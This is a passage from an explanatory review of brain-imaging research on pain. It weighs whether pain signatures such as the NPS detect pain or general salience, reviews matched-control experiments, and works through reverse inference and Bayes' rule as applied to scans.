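Critics of the salience argument had pointed out that volunteers might feel some pain even from stimuli that are not meant to hurt. In *The "pain matrix" in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by scanning two people born unable to feel pain. Both had mutations in the gene SCN9A that disable Nav1.7, a channel that lets sodium into nerve cells. Without this channel, the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord can't send the signals needed for pain, but touch is intact.

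The researchers tested the pain-free pair and four controls of similar age who feel pain normally. They pressed a tip 0.2 millimetres wide against the back of each person's right hand 24 times, for one second each time, with about the force of a 47-gram weight. Both groups rated the strength of the sensation about equally on a ten-point scale, at 4.6 for the pain-free pair and 4.4 for the controls. The controls rated the pain at 3.2 on average, while the pain-free pair felt none.

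Salomons and colleagues defined the pain matrix from a pooled analysis of 139 pain studies. They compared two people who felt no pain with four who did, and found no significant difference in average activity, either across the whole matrix or in the thalamus, insula, anterior cingulate cortex or secondary somatosensory cortex. These averages alone would have given no reason to think that two of the six people felt no pain.

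One such person is enough to refute the claim that activity in the pain matrix always means pain. But the study is far too small to show that the two groups' responses were the same. With two people in one group and four in the other, a standard test would detect a difference only if the group averages were about 2.4 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures the typical spread between people), so it would almost certainly have missed a moderate difference. The team also had to discard the scans taken during heat because of head movements.

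In Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain*, Wager also argues that the researchers never isolated the pain-related part of the controls' response, so they had nothing to compare with the pain-free pair. The pinprick was only mildly painful, and everyone could feel the touch. If touch and surprise caused most of the response in both groups, their averages would look alike even if pain added to the controls' response. Wager would have increased the intensity of the stimulus and compared how brain activity changed in the two groups.

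Mouraux, who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that he would be more cautious about the result if it were the only evidence, but that he finds it convincing together with the earlier work. His view is reasonable for regional activity, but the study did not test the NPS, because Salomons and colleagues compared activation levels within regions rather than calculating a weighted score.

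### Two pathways through the thalamus

A flash of light and a burn activate many of the same brain regions. *A two-system theory of sensory-evoked brain responses* (Somervail, Perovic and colleagues, 2025) attributes this overlap to a part of the sensory system that neuroscientists once studied intensively but have since neglected. According to the theory, a sudden stimulus sends signals to the cortex along two parallel routes, both through the thalamus.

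The lemniscal pathways carry detailed information to the primary cortex of each sense. A tone activates cells tuned to its pitch, and a touch activates cells that represent the patch of skin touched. These pathways can follow stimuli that repeat as often as ten times a second, and they also respond to slow or constant ones, such as steady pressure.

The extralemniscal pathway combines signals from all the senses in the brainstem and the inner parts of the thalamus, where most of the information about which sense they came from is lost. The signals then spread across much of the cortex. The pathway responds to sudden change, and its response falls sharply when a stimulus repeats at predictable intervals shorter than about two seconds. On the scalp, this response appears as a large wave that is strongest at the crown of the head.

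Much of the evidence comes from animal experiments. In rats, barbiturate anaesthesia abolished the widespread wave that follows a sound but left the early response of the auditory cortex intact. Removing the auditory cortex eliminated the early response but not the widespread wave. In cats and monkeys, electrically stimulating the part of the thalamus that serves touch produced a small response in one area of cortex. Stimulating a few millimetres closer to the midline produced a large response across much of the cortex.

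The theory could also explain the experiment with three laser pulses. The pulses came predictably, one second apart, so the extralemniscal response would shrink. The lemniscal pathways, which Somervail and colleagues take to include the route for painful heat, could still signal each burn. They hypothesize that the widespread response briefly interrupts whatever the brain is doing and prepares it to react, but say this still needs testing. They are also unsure which cells in the thalamus produce the response.

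In a typical consciousness experiment, people receive very faint stimuli and report which ones they noticed. The noticed stimuli often produce a widespread electrical wave called the P3, which some researchers interpret as a sign of awareness. Somervail and colleagues think it is probably another extralemniscal response. The P3 appears after surprising stimuli in any of the senses, and it disappears in experiments that control for whether the stimulus matters to the person's task.

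Most anaesthetics abolish both consciousness and the extralemniscal response, which makes it easier to mistake the response for a sign of consciousness. But the anaesthetic chloralose abolishes consciousness while strengthening the response. A widespread reaction to a sudden pinch is therefore weak evidence of awareness, and the same problem affects brain scans of unresponsive patients.

The theory mainly concerns sudden, isolated stimuli, and it is less clear how well it explains responses to longer ones. The laser pulses in the 2011 study lasted five thousandths of a second, while each burn in the original NPS study lasted ten seconds. The onset of the heat may have triggered an extralemniscal response, but the rest of the burn may not have. The case for salience also depends heavily on one group of collaborators. Iannetti co-wrote this paper, the 2011 study, the study of pain-free people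 and *The Pain Matrix Reloaded*.

### Patterns and contributions

Wager accepts that regions of the pain matrix may not be specific to pain, but he told Scientific American that particular patterns of activity within them are specific to it. For example, suppose painful heat raises activity in a region's two voxels by 3 and 1, while a loud noise raises it by 1 and 3. The average increase is 2 in both cases, but a signature with weights of 1 and −1 would give the heat a score of 2 and the noise a score of −2.

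The study that introduced the NPS provides some evidence for this, since the signature could distinguish painful heat from social rejection even within regions that both activated. But the study used a photo of an ex-partner to evoke rejection, so only the heat stimulated the skin. Mouraux and colleagues found activity common to painful and painless stimulation of the skin, and such activity could help distinguish the heat from the photo without being specific to pain. Tests with stimuli matched for salience would provide better evidence.

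Another reply is that a response can contribute to pain without being unique to it. *Pain matrices and neuropathic pain matrices* proposes a system with several levels. At the first level, areas around the back of the insula receive signals from the spinal cord about possible tissue damage. The second level is a network that includes the front of the insula and parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. Pain becomes conscious only when these areas are active together. Damaging any one of them doesn't abolish pain, and stimulating one doesn't cause it. Areas at a third level can then change the experience according to a person's beliefs and emotions.

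This account is largely compatible with the salience argument. Legrain and colleagues acknowledge that attention affects how painful a stimulus feels, so a system that directs attention may help to produce pain. The disagreement is about what an observer can infer from activity in the second-level network. If that network also responds to a whistle, its activity is poor evidence of pain, even if nobody could feel pain without it.

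*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a patient with widespread damage to the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides of the brain. The patient still reported pain, grimaced, cried out and pulled away, sometimes excessively. The study concludes that these regions are not necessary for the suffering in pain and may do more to regulate it than to produce it. One patient can't show how pain arises in an intact brain, but the case is a reason not to treat low activity in these regions as proof that someone isn't suffering. Salomons calls ruling out pain the "most dangerous" use of brain imaging.

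### Experiments that could separate the views

Researchers could test whether a signature tracks pain or salience by giving people equally painful stimuli at predictable and unpredictable times and comparing the signature's scores. The scores should be the same if it tracks pain, and higher for the unpredictable stimuli if it tracks salience. Repeating the three-pulse experiment in an fMRI scanner would not work well, because the BOLD signal is so slow that the responses to pulses one second apart would overlap.

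The reverse experiment would keep salience constant and change pain, and Wager's suggested comparison comes close to this. Suppose a signature's score rose with the force of a pinprick in ordinary volunteers but not in people with a mutation that prevents them from feeling pain. If both groups found the pinpricks equally attention-grabbing, it would be hard to attribute the rise to salience. If the score rose just as much in both groups, the signature would be tracking something other than pain. Few people have the mutation, so the study would probably be small.

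Some brain measures may track pain better than regional activity does. The abstract of a talk, *The “pain matrix” reloaded*, reports that fast rhythms in the primary sensory cortex, called gamma oscillations, followed pain ratings more closely even when researchers changed the salience of the stimulus. The fMRI study *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* found that painful and painless stimuli activated roughly the same regions, but how strongly each person's brain responded was more closely related to their sensitivity to pain than to their sensitivity to touch, sound or light. Some people tend to give high ratings to everything, which complicates this comparison.

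Imaging alone can't determine whether a region's activity helps to cause pain. *The posterior insular-opercular region and the search of a primary cortex* lists requirements for a region specific to nociception. The region should have plausible connections to the pathways that carry signals of tissue damage, and it should respond to harmful stimuli. Stimulating it directly should produce sensations like those that harmful stimuli cause, and damage to it should reduce nociception. The only area of the human cortex that comes close to meeting these requirements is around the back of the insula, and it also contains networks that are not specific to nociception.

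## Testing pain signatures against events that do not hurt

Testing a pain signature only against much milder sensations can make it look more specific to pain than it is. Suppose a signature measures only how intense a stimulus feels, on a ten-point scale. If volunteers rate painful heat at 7 and warmth at 2, a cutoff of 5 separates the two every time. But the signature would also classify an electric tingle as pain if it felt as strong as the heat but didn't hurt.

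### What a fair control needs

A fair control is a painless event that happens to the body, feels as intense as the pain and attracts as much attention. Warmth meets only the first condition, because it feels less intense than painful heat and is easier to ignore. *Brain regions preferentially responding to transient and iso-intense painful or tactile stimuli* reports that responses to pain and touch depend on perceived intensity in nearly all brain areas, and that earlier comparisons of hot and warm stimuli often did not account for this. In one of the 2013 tests, the NPS distinguished strong from mild warmth, so intensity probably also helped it distinguish painful heat from warmth.

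Pictures and memories of rejection, such as the photo of an ex-partner in the 2013 study, may hold someone's attention as well as a burn does, but they are also imperfect comparisons with pain because nothing touches the skin.

Researchers usually match painful and painless stimuli by people's ratings rather than by physical strength, because a laser pulse and a tone have no common unit and people differ in how strongly they feel each of them. *The parietal operculum preferentially encodes heat pain and not salience* describes an experiment that instead matched painful heat and sounds by skin conductance, which rises when something arousing makes a person sweat slightly. The parietal operculum, a region that includes the secondary somatosensory cortex, still responded preferentially to the heat. However, the researchers had to exclude a substantial number of volunteers, some because their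 skin response didn't follow the strength of the stimulus and others because it was skewed towards heat.

It is less obvious whether the control should also be as unpleasant as the pain. Pain is unpleasant by definition, so a signature that distinguishes it from an equally unpleasant control must detect something other than unpleasantness. If the control is less unpleasant, the signature may be responding to unpleasantness in general, which would be a flaw in a test for pain but perhaps not in a test for suffering.

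### The dispute over the NPS

In 2016 Iannetti and Li Hu, another pain researcher, criticised the way scientists used machine learning to predict pain from brain scans. *Spatial Patterns of Brain Activity Preferentially Reflecting Transient Pain and Stimulus Intensity* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2019) restates their objection that, in every test of the NPS's specificity, the painless condition either was not explicitly matched with the pain for salience and unpleasantness or did not involve bodily sensation. The same pattern might therefore appear during an equally salient painless stimulus.

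Zunhammer, Bingel and Wager (2016) replied in the same journal with *Issues in Pain Prediction*. They agreed that the field needed rules for using machine learning, but thought that several of Hu and Iannetti's opinions rested on "flawed premises".

Later evidence supports part of Wager's position. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* reports a test of the NPS on 18 studies of 15 people each. In six of them, researchers caused pain with heat, pressure or rectal stimulation. The other 12 were about negative emotion or cognitive control, the ability to direct one's thoughts and actions towards a goal. The signature detected pain with 73% sensitivity and 92% specificity. In *Brain mediators of negative affect-induced physical symptom reporting*, healthy people's NPS responses were slightly lower for negative stimuli than for neutral ones.

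These results make it unlikely that the NPS responds to upsetting or mentally demanding experiences in general. But the emotional and mental tasks did not produce bodily sensations as intense as the pain, so the results don't answer Hu and Iannetti's objection.

### Pain against touch, sound and light

Liang's team, which included Iannetti and Mouraux, made a much stricter comparison using two sets of scans. The first came from Mouraux and colleagues' 2011 study, in which 14 volunteers in Oxford received painful laser pulses and painless electric pulses, tones and light. The second came from 51 volunteers in Tianjin, who received laser pulses on the foot and painless electric pulses at the ankle. The researchers adjusted both kinds of pulse so that each person rated the weaker ones about 3 out of 10 for intensity and the stronger ones about 6.

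The team matched salience in the Oxford data by choosing which volunteers to include. Nine of the 14 had found the laser more salient than the electric pulse, and five had found it less salient. The team kept those five, along with five of the nine whose differences were about as large in the opposite direction. A classifier that always called the more salient stimulus painful would then be right for five of the ten people, the same as chance. After this matching, the average salience ratings were 5.50 for the laser and 5.53 for the electric pulse. The same procedure left ten people for the comparison with sound and eight for light.

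The team used the Tianjin volunteers' ratings of every stimulus to pair each laser pulse with an electric pulse that the same person had rated within half a point, and discarded laser pulses without a match. The average intensity ratings were 4.33 for pain and 4.34 for touch. In a separate experiment, laser and electric pulses of equal intensity also received similar ratings for salience and unpleasantness.

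Before training any classifier, the team compared average activity in ten regions of the pain matrix, five on each side of the brain. In the Oxford data, no region responded differently to pain and touch or to pain and sound, and only the left insula and left thalamus responded more to pain than to light. In the larger Tianjin group, all but the left and right anterior cingulate cortex responded more to pain than to touch. The small number of Oxford volunteers may therefore explain part of the apparent similarity between pain and other stimuli in that group.

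The classifier was a linear support vector machine. Like the NPS, it gives each voxel a weight and adds up the weighted activity, but its weights are those that best separate two groups of maps. As with the NPS, the researchers tested it each time on a person left out of its training. They also rescaled every map to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the pain matrix, so the classifier could not succeed just because pain produced a stronger response overall. It still performed significantly better than chance at distinguishing pain from touch, sound and light in the Oxford data, and pain from touch in the Tianjin data.

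The team then tested whether a classifier trained in one city worked in the other, which is harder because the scanners and the timing of the stimuli differed. The classifier trained on the Tianjin data distinguished pain from touch with 80% accuracy in the Oxford data, correctly labeling 16 of 20 maps (two from each of the ten matched volunteers). The classifier trained on the Oxford data reached 69% in the Tianjin data, where guessing would give 50%.

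The pain matrix also contained information about intensity. Another set of classifiers could separate strong or highly salient stimuli from weaker ones, whichever sense was involved. They transferred less well between cities, with accuracies of 70% and 58%, and the 70% was not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues suggest several practical reasons, including that the Oxford volunteers rated salience while the Tianjin volunteers rated intensity, and that the rescaling removed differences in overall response strength. The weaker transfer is therefore poor evidence that the pain matrix carries less information about intensity than about pain.

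Brain regions outside the pain matrix were less useful for telling pain from touch. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in the Oxford data when they used only voxels outside the pain matrix. For the last column, the classifiers used a random selection of these voxels, equal in number to those in the pain matrix, because having more voxels may give a classifier an advantage.

| Comparison | All voxels outside the pain matrix | Same number of voxels as the pain matrix |
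|---|---|---|
| Pain and touch | 55% | 45% |
| Pain and sound | 90% | 75% |
| Pain and light | 100% | 94% |

The high figures for sound and light are unsurprising because the brain's hearing and visual areas lie outside the pain matrix. In the Tianjin data, voxels outside the pain matrix also distinguished pain from touch, partly through areas that represent the foot. But none of these outside patterns worked in the other city's data. Classifiers limited to a single region of the pain matrix, such as the insula, also failed there, so the information that transfers between the datasets seems to be spread over several regions.

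Liang and colleagues conclude that activity in the pain matrix carries information about both pain and intensity. This partly answers Hu and Iannetti, because it shows that a signature could in principle pass a matched test, but it doesn't show that the NPS would. Liang's team trained new classifiers to separate pain from matched stimuli, whereas Wager's team trained the NPS to predict ratings of heat at different temperatures, where pain and intensity rise together. The NPS also has clusters of negative weights that the new classifiers did not reproduce consistently.

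The new classifiers may not be detecting felt pain either. Only the laser produced heat or activated the spinothalamic system, which carries signals about temperature and tissue damage from the spinal cord to the thalamus. A classifier could have used either difference instead of pain. Painless heat that felt as intense as the laser would be a useful control, but heat that intense usually hurts.

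### Breathlessness and finger tapping

In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature against breathlessness*, Harrison, Hayen and colleagues (2021), including Wager, tested the NPS itself on painless bodily events. In their first experiment, 40 volunteers learned that one shape on a screen meant breathing in would soon become difficult, and another meant it would stay easy. A device then resisted their breath for 5 to 25 seconds at a time. At other times, the volunteers tapped their right thumb against their fingers for 15 seconds.

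The average NPS response was 53 while people waited for the resistance, 55 while they breathed against it and 70 while they tapped their fingers. All three were clearly above zero. In a second experiment with 19 other people, the average was 35 during the wait and 38 during the resistance.

These numbers can't be compared with the cutoff of 1.40 from 2013, because the scanners and data processing differed. They also don't show that tapping resembles pain more than breathlessness does. The researchers compared the response to tapping with a resting baseline, but compared the response to difficult breathing with the response to easy breathing, which removes whatever both kinds of breathing have in common.

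Neither experiment included a painful stimulus, so nobody knows how high these volunteers would have scored in pain. If a burn had scored 600, a sensible cutoff would have classified breathlessness and tapping as painless, but if it had scored 60, the signature could not have distinguished them from pain. Harrison and colleagues say that an ideal test would give the same people several levels of pain and compare their responses to breathlessness with the resulting scale. The experiments show that an NPS response above zero is not enough to identify pain, but without such a comparison they don't establish the signature's false-alarm rate.

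The team also calculated scores from separate parts of the signature. The parts in the thalamus, the secondary somatosensory cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the front and middle of the insula responded to both difficult breathing and tapping. The part in the upper rear of the insula (the dorsal posterior insula) didn't respond positively to anything the team tried. The team proposes new classifiers that would require particular combinations of local responses, perhaps including one in this region. Such a rule might prevent false alarms, but without painful trials the team couldn't tell how many cases of real pain it would miss.

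The response to breathlessness would be a false alarm in a test for pain, but it might count as correct in a test for suffering, because breathlessness can be frightening and very unpleasant.

The second experiment gives some evidence that the score followed distress. Its volunteers completed the breathing task once with the opioid remifentanil and once with a saline placebo. With the drug, their average unpleasantness rating fell from 61 to 49 out of 100, while their intensity rating barely changed, from 71 to 68. The average NPS response to the resistance fell from 38 to 13, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. However, remifentanil acts directly on the brain, so the score may have fallen for reasons other than lower distress. The drug also didn't change the NPS response while volunteers waited for the resistance.

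Finger tapping is a bigger problem for this interpretation, because it raised the score and is hardly distressing. Upsetting sights and sounds slightly lowered the score, so it would be a poor measure of distress. Harrison and colleagues suggest that pain, breathlessness and tapping all involve turning bodily signals into action, or preparing to act. Emotional tasks may also engage other brain systems, which would make the overall pattern less like the NPS. If Harrison and colleagues are right, the signature partly reflects the brain preparing to deal with something happening to the body.

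### Painful heat and unpleasant tastes

Disgustingly salty water is a closer match for pain than a photograph is, because it causes an intense, unpleasant bodily sensation. In *Domain-General Neural Effects of Associative Learning and Expectations on Pain*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 people to receive painful heat on the forearm, salt water or sugar water. After excluding people who moved too much in the scanner, they had 18 people in the heat group and 17 in each taste group. They set low, medium and high levels of the stimulus for each person, intended to feel like 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point intensity scale.

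From the low to the high stimulus level, the average NPS response rose by 0.99 for heat and 0.45 for salt, and it didn't change significantly for sugar. The increase for heat was significantly larger than for either taste. Intensity can't easily explain this, because people in the salt group gave higher intensity ratings on average (5.5, compared with 4.2 for heat). Unpleasantness isn't a good explanation either, since unpleasantness ratings for heat and salt didn't differ significantly. A second pain signature, which predicts pain independently of stimulus intensity, also responded more strongly to heat than to the tastes.

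The result supports the NPS, but the NPS responded to salt almost half as strongly as it did to heat. A score a little above someone's usual level could therefore mean mild pain or a disgusting taste. At the high level, the salt water was about three times as salty as the sea, so it may also have stung. The team couldn't attribute the response to unpleasantness, because the difference between the responses to salt and sugar was not statistically significant.

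The groups also contained different people, and the NPS is much less reliable for comparisons between people than within one person. Zhao and colleagues matched people on intensity rather than salience, so a burn may have attracted more attention than a mouthful of salt water.

Activity in the dorsal posterior insula can change with expectation even when the stimulus does not, which is relevant to the proposal to rely on this region. Before each stimulus, people saw a cue they had learned to associate with the high or low level. When the team pooled all three groups, activity in the right dorsal posterior insula during identical medium stimuli was higher after the cue for the less unpleasant outcome.

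### Sensitivity to pain and to other senses

Researchers have also compared pain with other senses by looking at differences between people. If a brain response relates to pain in particular, people with a stronger response should report more pain from the same stimulus, and the link between response and reported intensity should be weaker for touch, sound or light. *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals* found this pattern in 399 people who received all four kinds of stimulus. The link was stronger for pain than for sound or light across much of the pain matrix, but it was stronger for pain than for touch only in small areas, mainly ones involved in touch and movement. As in the other experiments, pain was hardest to separate from another sensation on the skin.

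The researchers also trained a new model to predict people's sensitivity to pain and compared it with the NPS. In a test group of 200 people, the NPS predicted who was more sensitive, which Han and colleagues had not found reliably in their smaller studies. But the NPS failed in some other datasets where the new model succeeded, including one with older adults and patients with chronic pain. The new model explained only about 20% of the variation in sensitivity between people. Its weights had almost nothing in common with those of the NPS, so two signatures can both predict pain using very different patterns.

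Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, found a similar contrast with EEG. They measured how well people could tell two levels of pain apart. Someone who rated a weaker laser pulse at 3 and a stronger one at 5, for example, had a score of 2. They compared these scores with how much more the EEG signal fluctuated, within tenths of a second, for the stronger pulse than for the weaker one. In three groups of more than 100 people each, the correlation was between 0.34 and 0.43. They found no significant correlation for touch, sound or light.

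These studies make it less likely that the brain's response to pain is just its response to any salient event. But they examine how strongly different people react to a known stimulus, whereas a doctor who sees a large response in an unresponsive patient has to infer its cause. The patient could be sensitive and in mild pain, less sensitive and in severe pain, or startled.

### The comparisons so far

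No experiment in the table tested the NPS on painful and painless skin stimulation that the same people found equally intense and equally salient.

| Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Painful heat and warmth | The NPS usually separates them | Painful heat is also more intense and salient |
| Painful heat and a photo of an ex-partner | The NPS usually scores the heat higher | The photo involves no bodily stimulus |
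| Pain and tasks involving emotion or cognitive control | The NPS has 73% sensitivity and 92% specificity | The tasks are not matched bodily sensations |
| Painful heat and sound, matched by skin conductance | The parietal operculum responds preferentially to heat pain | Many volunteers excluded; sound is not a bodily stimulus |
| Laser pain and matched touch, sound or light | New classifiers separate them; 80% and 69% accuracy for touch across datasets | No test of the NPS; only the laser produced heat |
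| Difficult breathing and waiting for it | The NPS responds to both | No painful stimulus for comparison |
| Finger tapping | The NPS responds, but its dorsal posterior insula part does not | No painful stimulus for comparison |
| Painful heat, salt water and sugar water | The NPS responds most to heat, less to salt and not significantly to sugar | Different people in each group; salience not matched |
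| fMRI responses and sensitivity to pain, touch, sound and light | The link is strongest for pain, but differs from touch only in small areas | Compares people's sensitivity; doesn't detect whether someone is in pain |
| EEG variability and the ability to tell intensities apart | Correlation for pain; no significant correlation for other senses | A non-significant result doesn't rule out a weaker link |

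## Reasoning backwards from brain activity to a mental state

When researchers measured the sensitivity of the NPS, they already knew which scans came from people in pain, so they could estimate P(high score | pain), the probability that someone in pain scores high. A doctor who scans an unresponsive patient has the score and needs P(pain | high score), the probability that a patient who scores high is in pain. This second probability can be low even when the first is high, because if pain is rare among the people scanned, most high scores may be false alarms.

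Neuroscientists call reasoning from brain activity back to a mental state "reverse inference". Poldrack saw it in a great many papers and wrote the best-known analysis of it, *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). In these papers, researchers found that a brain area was active during some task, noted that the same area had been active in earlier studies when people used a certain mental process, and concluded that the new task involved that process too. For example, one team scanned people who were punishing cheats in an economic game. They saw activity in the striatum, an area that responds to rewards, and inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding.

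The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the evidence. Rain makes streets wet, but a burst pipe can too, so a wet street doesn't prove that it rained. The inference would be logically valid only if no other mental process activated the area, and few brain areas are that selective. In 2011 Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists made this point in a letter to The New York Times, which had published an article that used activity in the insula to argue that people love their iPhones. The insula is also part of the pain matrix.

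Reverse inference can still provide evidence for a mental process without proving it, and Poldrack showed how to estimate the strength of that evidence. He searched BrainMap, a database of imaging results, for activity in part of Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8%), so activity was about 2.3 times as likely when language was involved. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language should raise that to 69% after seeing the activity. By a common convention, a ratio between 1 and 3, like this one, is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

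The ratio was 4.5 when the area was a cube 4 millimetres wide, but only 1.7 when the cube was 40 millimetres wide, presumably because a larger cube includes more tissue with other functions.

### Bayes' rule and the NPS

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest when probabilities are written as odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

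The prior odds describe how likely pain was before the scan, and the posterior odds describe how likely it is afterwards. For a high score, the likelihood ratio is the share of painful cases that score high divided by the share of painless cases that score high:

likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

In Study 3 of Wager and colleagues, the neurologic pain signature distinguished painful heat from a photo of an ex-partner with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is 0.85 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.1. If the prior probability of pain is 10%, a positive result gives posterior odds of 0.11 × 3.1, or about 0.35, so the probability of pain rises to about 26%.

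If 100 people were in pain and 900 were looking at a photo of an ex-partner, the signature would give a high score to 85 of the people in pain and 243 of the others. Only 85 of the 328 high scores, or 26%, would come from people in pain.

The likelihood ratio for a low score is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, here 0.15 ÷ 0.73, or about 0.21. A low score therefore lowers the probability of pain from the 10% prior to about 2%, or 15 of the 672 people with low scores.

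The next table repeats the calculation for other comparisons from the 2013 paper, always with a 10% prior. The first three rows come from the same 40 people and use the same cutoff.

| Alternative to painful heat | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a high score | Chance of pain after a high score | Chance of pain after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of an ex-partner (Study 3) | 85% | 73% | 3.1 | 26% | 2% |
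| Warmth (Study 3) | 85% | 78% | 3.9 | 30% | 2% |
| Photo of a friend (Study 3) | 85% | 88% | 7.1 | 44% | 2% |
| Warmth (Study 2) | 93% | 93% | 13 | 60% | 1% |

In Study 3, replacing the ex-partner with a friend as the comparison more than doubles the likelihood ratio, although the signature, the participants and the painful heat stay the same. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on what else could have been happening as well as on the signature. For a patient in a hospital bed, the alternatives may include breathlessness, nausea or a sudden noise. None of these studies measured how often those would push the signature's response above the cutoff.

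The population tested matters too, and all of these volunteers were healthy. Even among them, the two results for warmth differ greatly, partly because Study 2 used its own cutoff. The estimates are also imprecise. Across the 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity (76% to 94%) and specificity (61% to 84%) in the ex-partner comparison, a high score could raise the probability from the prior of 10% to as little as 18% or as much as 40%.

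The paper also reports a positive predictive value of 76% for this comparison, meaning that 76% of the high scores came from painful heat. That figure is correct for the experiment, where half of the scans were taken during painful heat, but it would mislead a doctor whose patients are seldom in pain.

If the errors in two scans of the same person were independent, two high scores would each multiply the prior odds of pain by 3.1, raising a 10% probability to 52%. The actual increase would be smaller, because some people score high for reasons unrelated to pain and would probably score high again.

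### The dispute over the cingulate cortex

A dispute about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), a part of the pain matrix near the midline of the brain, also centered on the prior and the choice of alternatives. Researchers have linked the dACC to pain, self-control, conflict between competing responses, and salience. Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, argued that most of these claims relied on inference in the wrong direction. They knew that many tasks activate the dACC and wanted to find out which mental process its activity best indicates.

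Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth, the database that Wager's team had used to choose regions for the NPS. By 2015 it held results from 10,903 studies. For each study, Neurosynth records the locations of reported brain activity and the words used in the paper. It then calculates how strongly each word is associated with activity at each location. Lieberman and Eisenberger compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight points along the dACC. "Pain" had a statistically significant association with activity at seven of the points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. They concluded that pain was the best interpretation of dACC activity.

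Yarkoni (2015), the creator of Neurosynth, disagreed in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. He accepted that parts of the dACC are active more often in pain studies than in many others, but thought the claim of selectivity went far beyond the data.

His most basic objection, developed in a second reply, *Still not selective* (2015), concerned base rates. Neurosynth's website calculates probabilities as if every word appeared in half of all studies. This makes it easier to compare common words with rare ones, and Lieberman and Eisenberger cited it as a safeguard against bias towards common words. They also warned that the percentages can't be taken literally. With this setting, activity in pain-related areas gives a probability of roughly 70% to 90% that a study mentions pain. But "pain" appears in only about 3.5% of the studies. Using that figure instead, the highest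 probability anywhere in the brain is 15% to 20%, in the back of the insula, and in most of the dACC it is no more than 10%.

The two calculations use the same brain data but different priors. A likelihood ratio of 5.7, for instance, turns a prior of 50% into 85% and a prior of 3.5% into 17%. With the real base rates, the best single guess about a study with dACC activity was movement rather than pain, because "motor" appears in about 18% of studies. Fear was even harder to infer than pain. The word appears in only 2% of studies, and activity at no location in the brain raised its probability above 5%.

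Lieberman and Eisenberger based their comparison on z-scores, which measure how confident researchers can be that an association exists. Yarkoni pointed out that a z-score depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the association. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can produce a higher z-score than a psychotherapy trial with 100, even if the therapy works better. When Yarkoni instead ranked words by probability, using the even prior, "pain" no longer ranked first at most locations in the dACC. At one location, it ranked behind "experiencing" and just ahead of "empathic".

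The choice of alternatives also favoured pain. Neurosynth covers more than 3,000 words, but the main statistical comparison tested "pain" against only three others. When Yarkoni compared pain directly with a wider range of topics, the dACC was active significantly more often in studies of pain than in studies of emotion or touch, but not significantly more often than in studies of salience, fear or the control of automatic bodily functions such as heart rate. These comparisons used only a few hundred studies each, so they could have missed real differences. They also can't correct for how strongly the experiments affected people. A hot plate reliably causes intense pain, while a disturbing photograph usually causes only mild disgust or fear. Even if the dACC responded equally to pain and emotion of equal strength, it could still be active more often in the published pain studies and so look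 like a pain region.

In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and eight colleagues then examined the labels. The group included Poldrack and Yarkoni, as well as Iannetti, who had disagreed with Wager about the NPS. They chose one of the seven points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had linked to pain, and found 647 studies that reported activity within eight millimetres of it. Instead of counting words, members of Wager's laboratory read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 studies and recorded what each was about. Only 12% were about pain, while half were about cognition. A 2018 review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, reports that 19% were about attention, 12% each about emotion and memory, and 8% about language.

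The 12% figure is compatible with a real association between the dACC and pain. If 3.5% is roughly the share of all studies that are about pain, activity at this point raises the odds of pain nearly fourfold. Much of the disagreement was about what "selective" means. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied to Yarkoni that they had meant that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other processes they compared, not that only pain activates it. But this weaker sense doesn't justify concluding that someone with an active dACC is probably in pain, which is the conclusion a doctor would need.

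Neither prior is suitable for a patient. The share of published studies that mention pain depends on what scientists choose to study, and Yarkoni acknowledges that pain could be ten times as common in real life as in Neurosynth. Someone who has just had surgery is much more likely to be in pain than a randomly chosen imaging study is to be about pain.

### Information that the brain may not use

A brain signature doesn't depend on the function of any one region, so it avoids some of the problems in the cingulate dispute. *Two kinds of reverse inference in cognitive neuroscience* argues that inferring mental states from patterns of activity overcomes important objections to the older methods, which rely on the location of activity. Weiskopf argues in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* that pattern analysis doesn't in itself answer the classic worries about reverse inference. Both positions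 have merit, because a pattern can have a much higher likelihood ratio than activity in a single region, but inferring a mental state from it still requires a prior and a realistic set of alternatives.

A pattern can also predict pain without revealing how the brain produces it. Gessell, Geib and De Brigard illustrate this with a thought experiment in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*. A neuroscientist shows people pictures of living and non-living things, and trains a decoder (a model that predicts what someone saw or felt from brain activity) to tell the two apart. After she dies, a colleague finds the scans and the pictures without their labels, and notices that some pictures show small things and the rest show large ones. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. The colleague trains a decoder for size,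 and it works just as well because it uses exactly the same patterns. The scans therefore don't reveal whether those patterns are about life or size.

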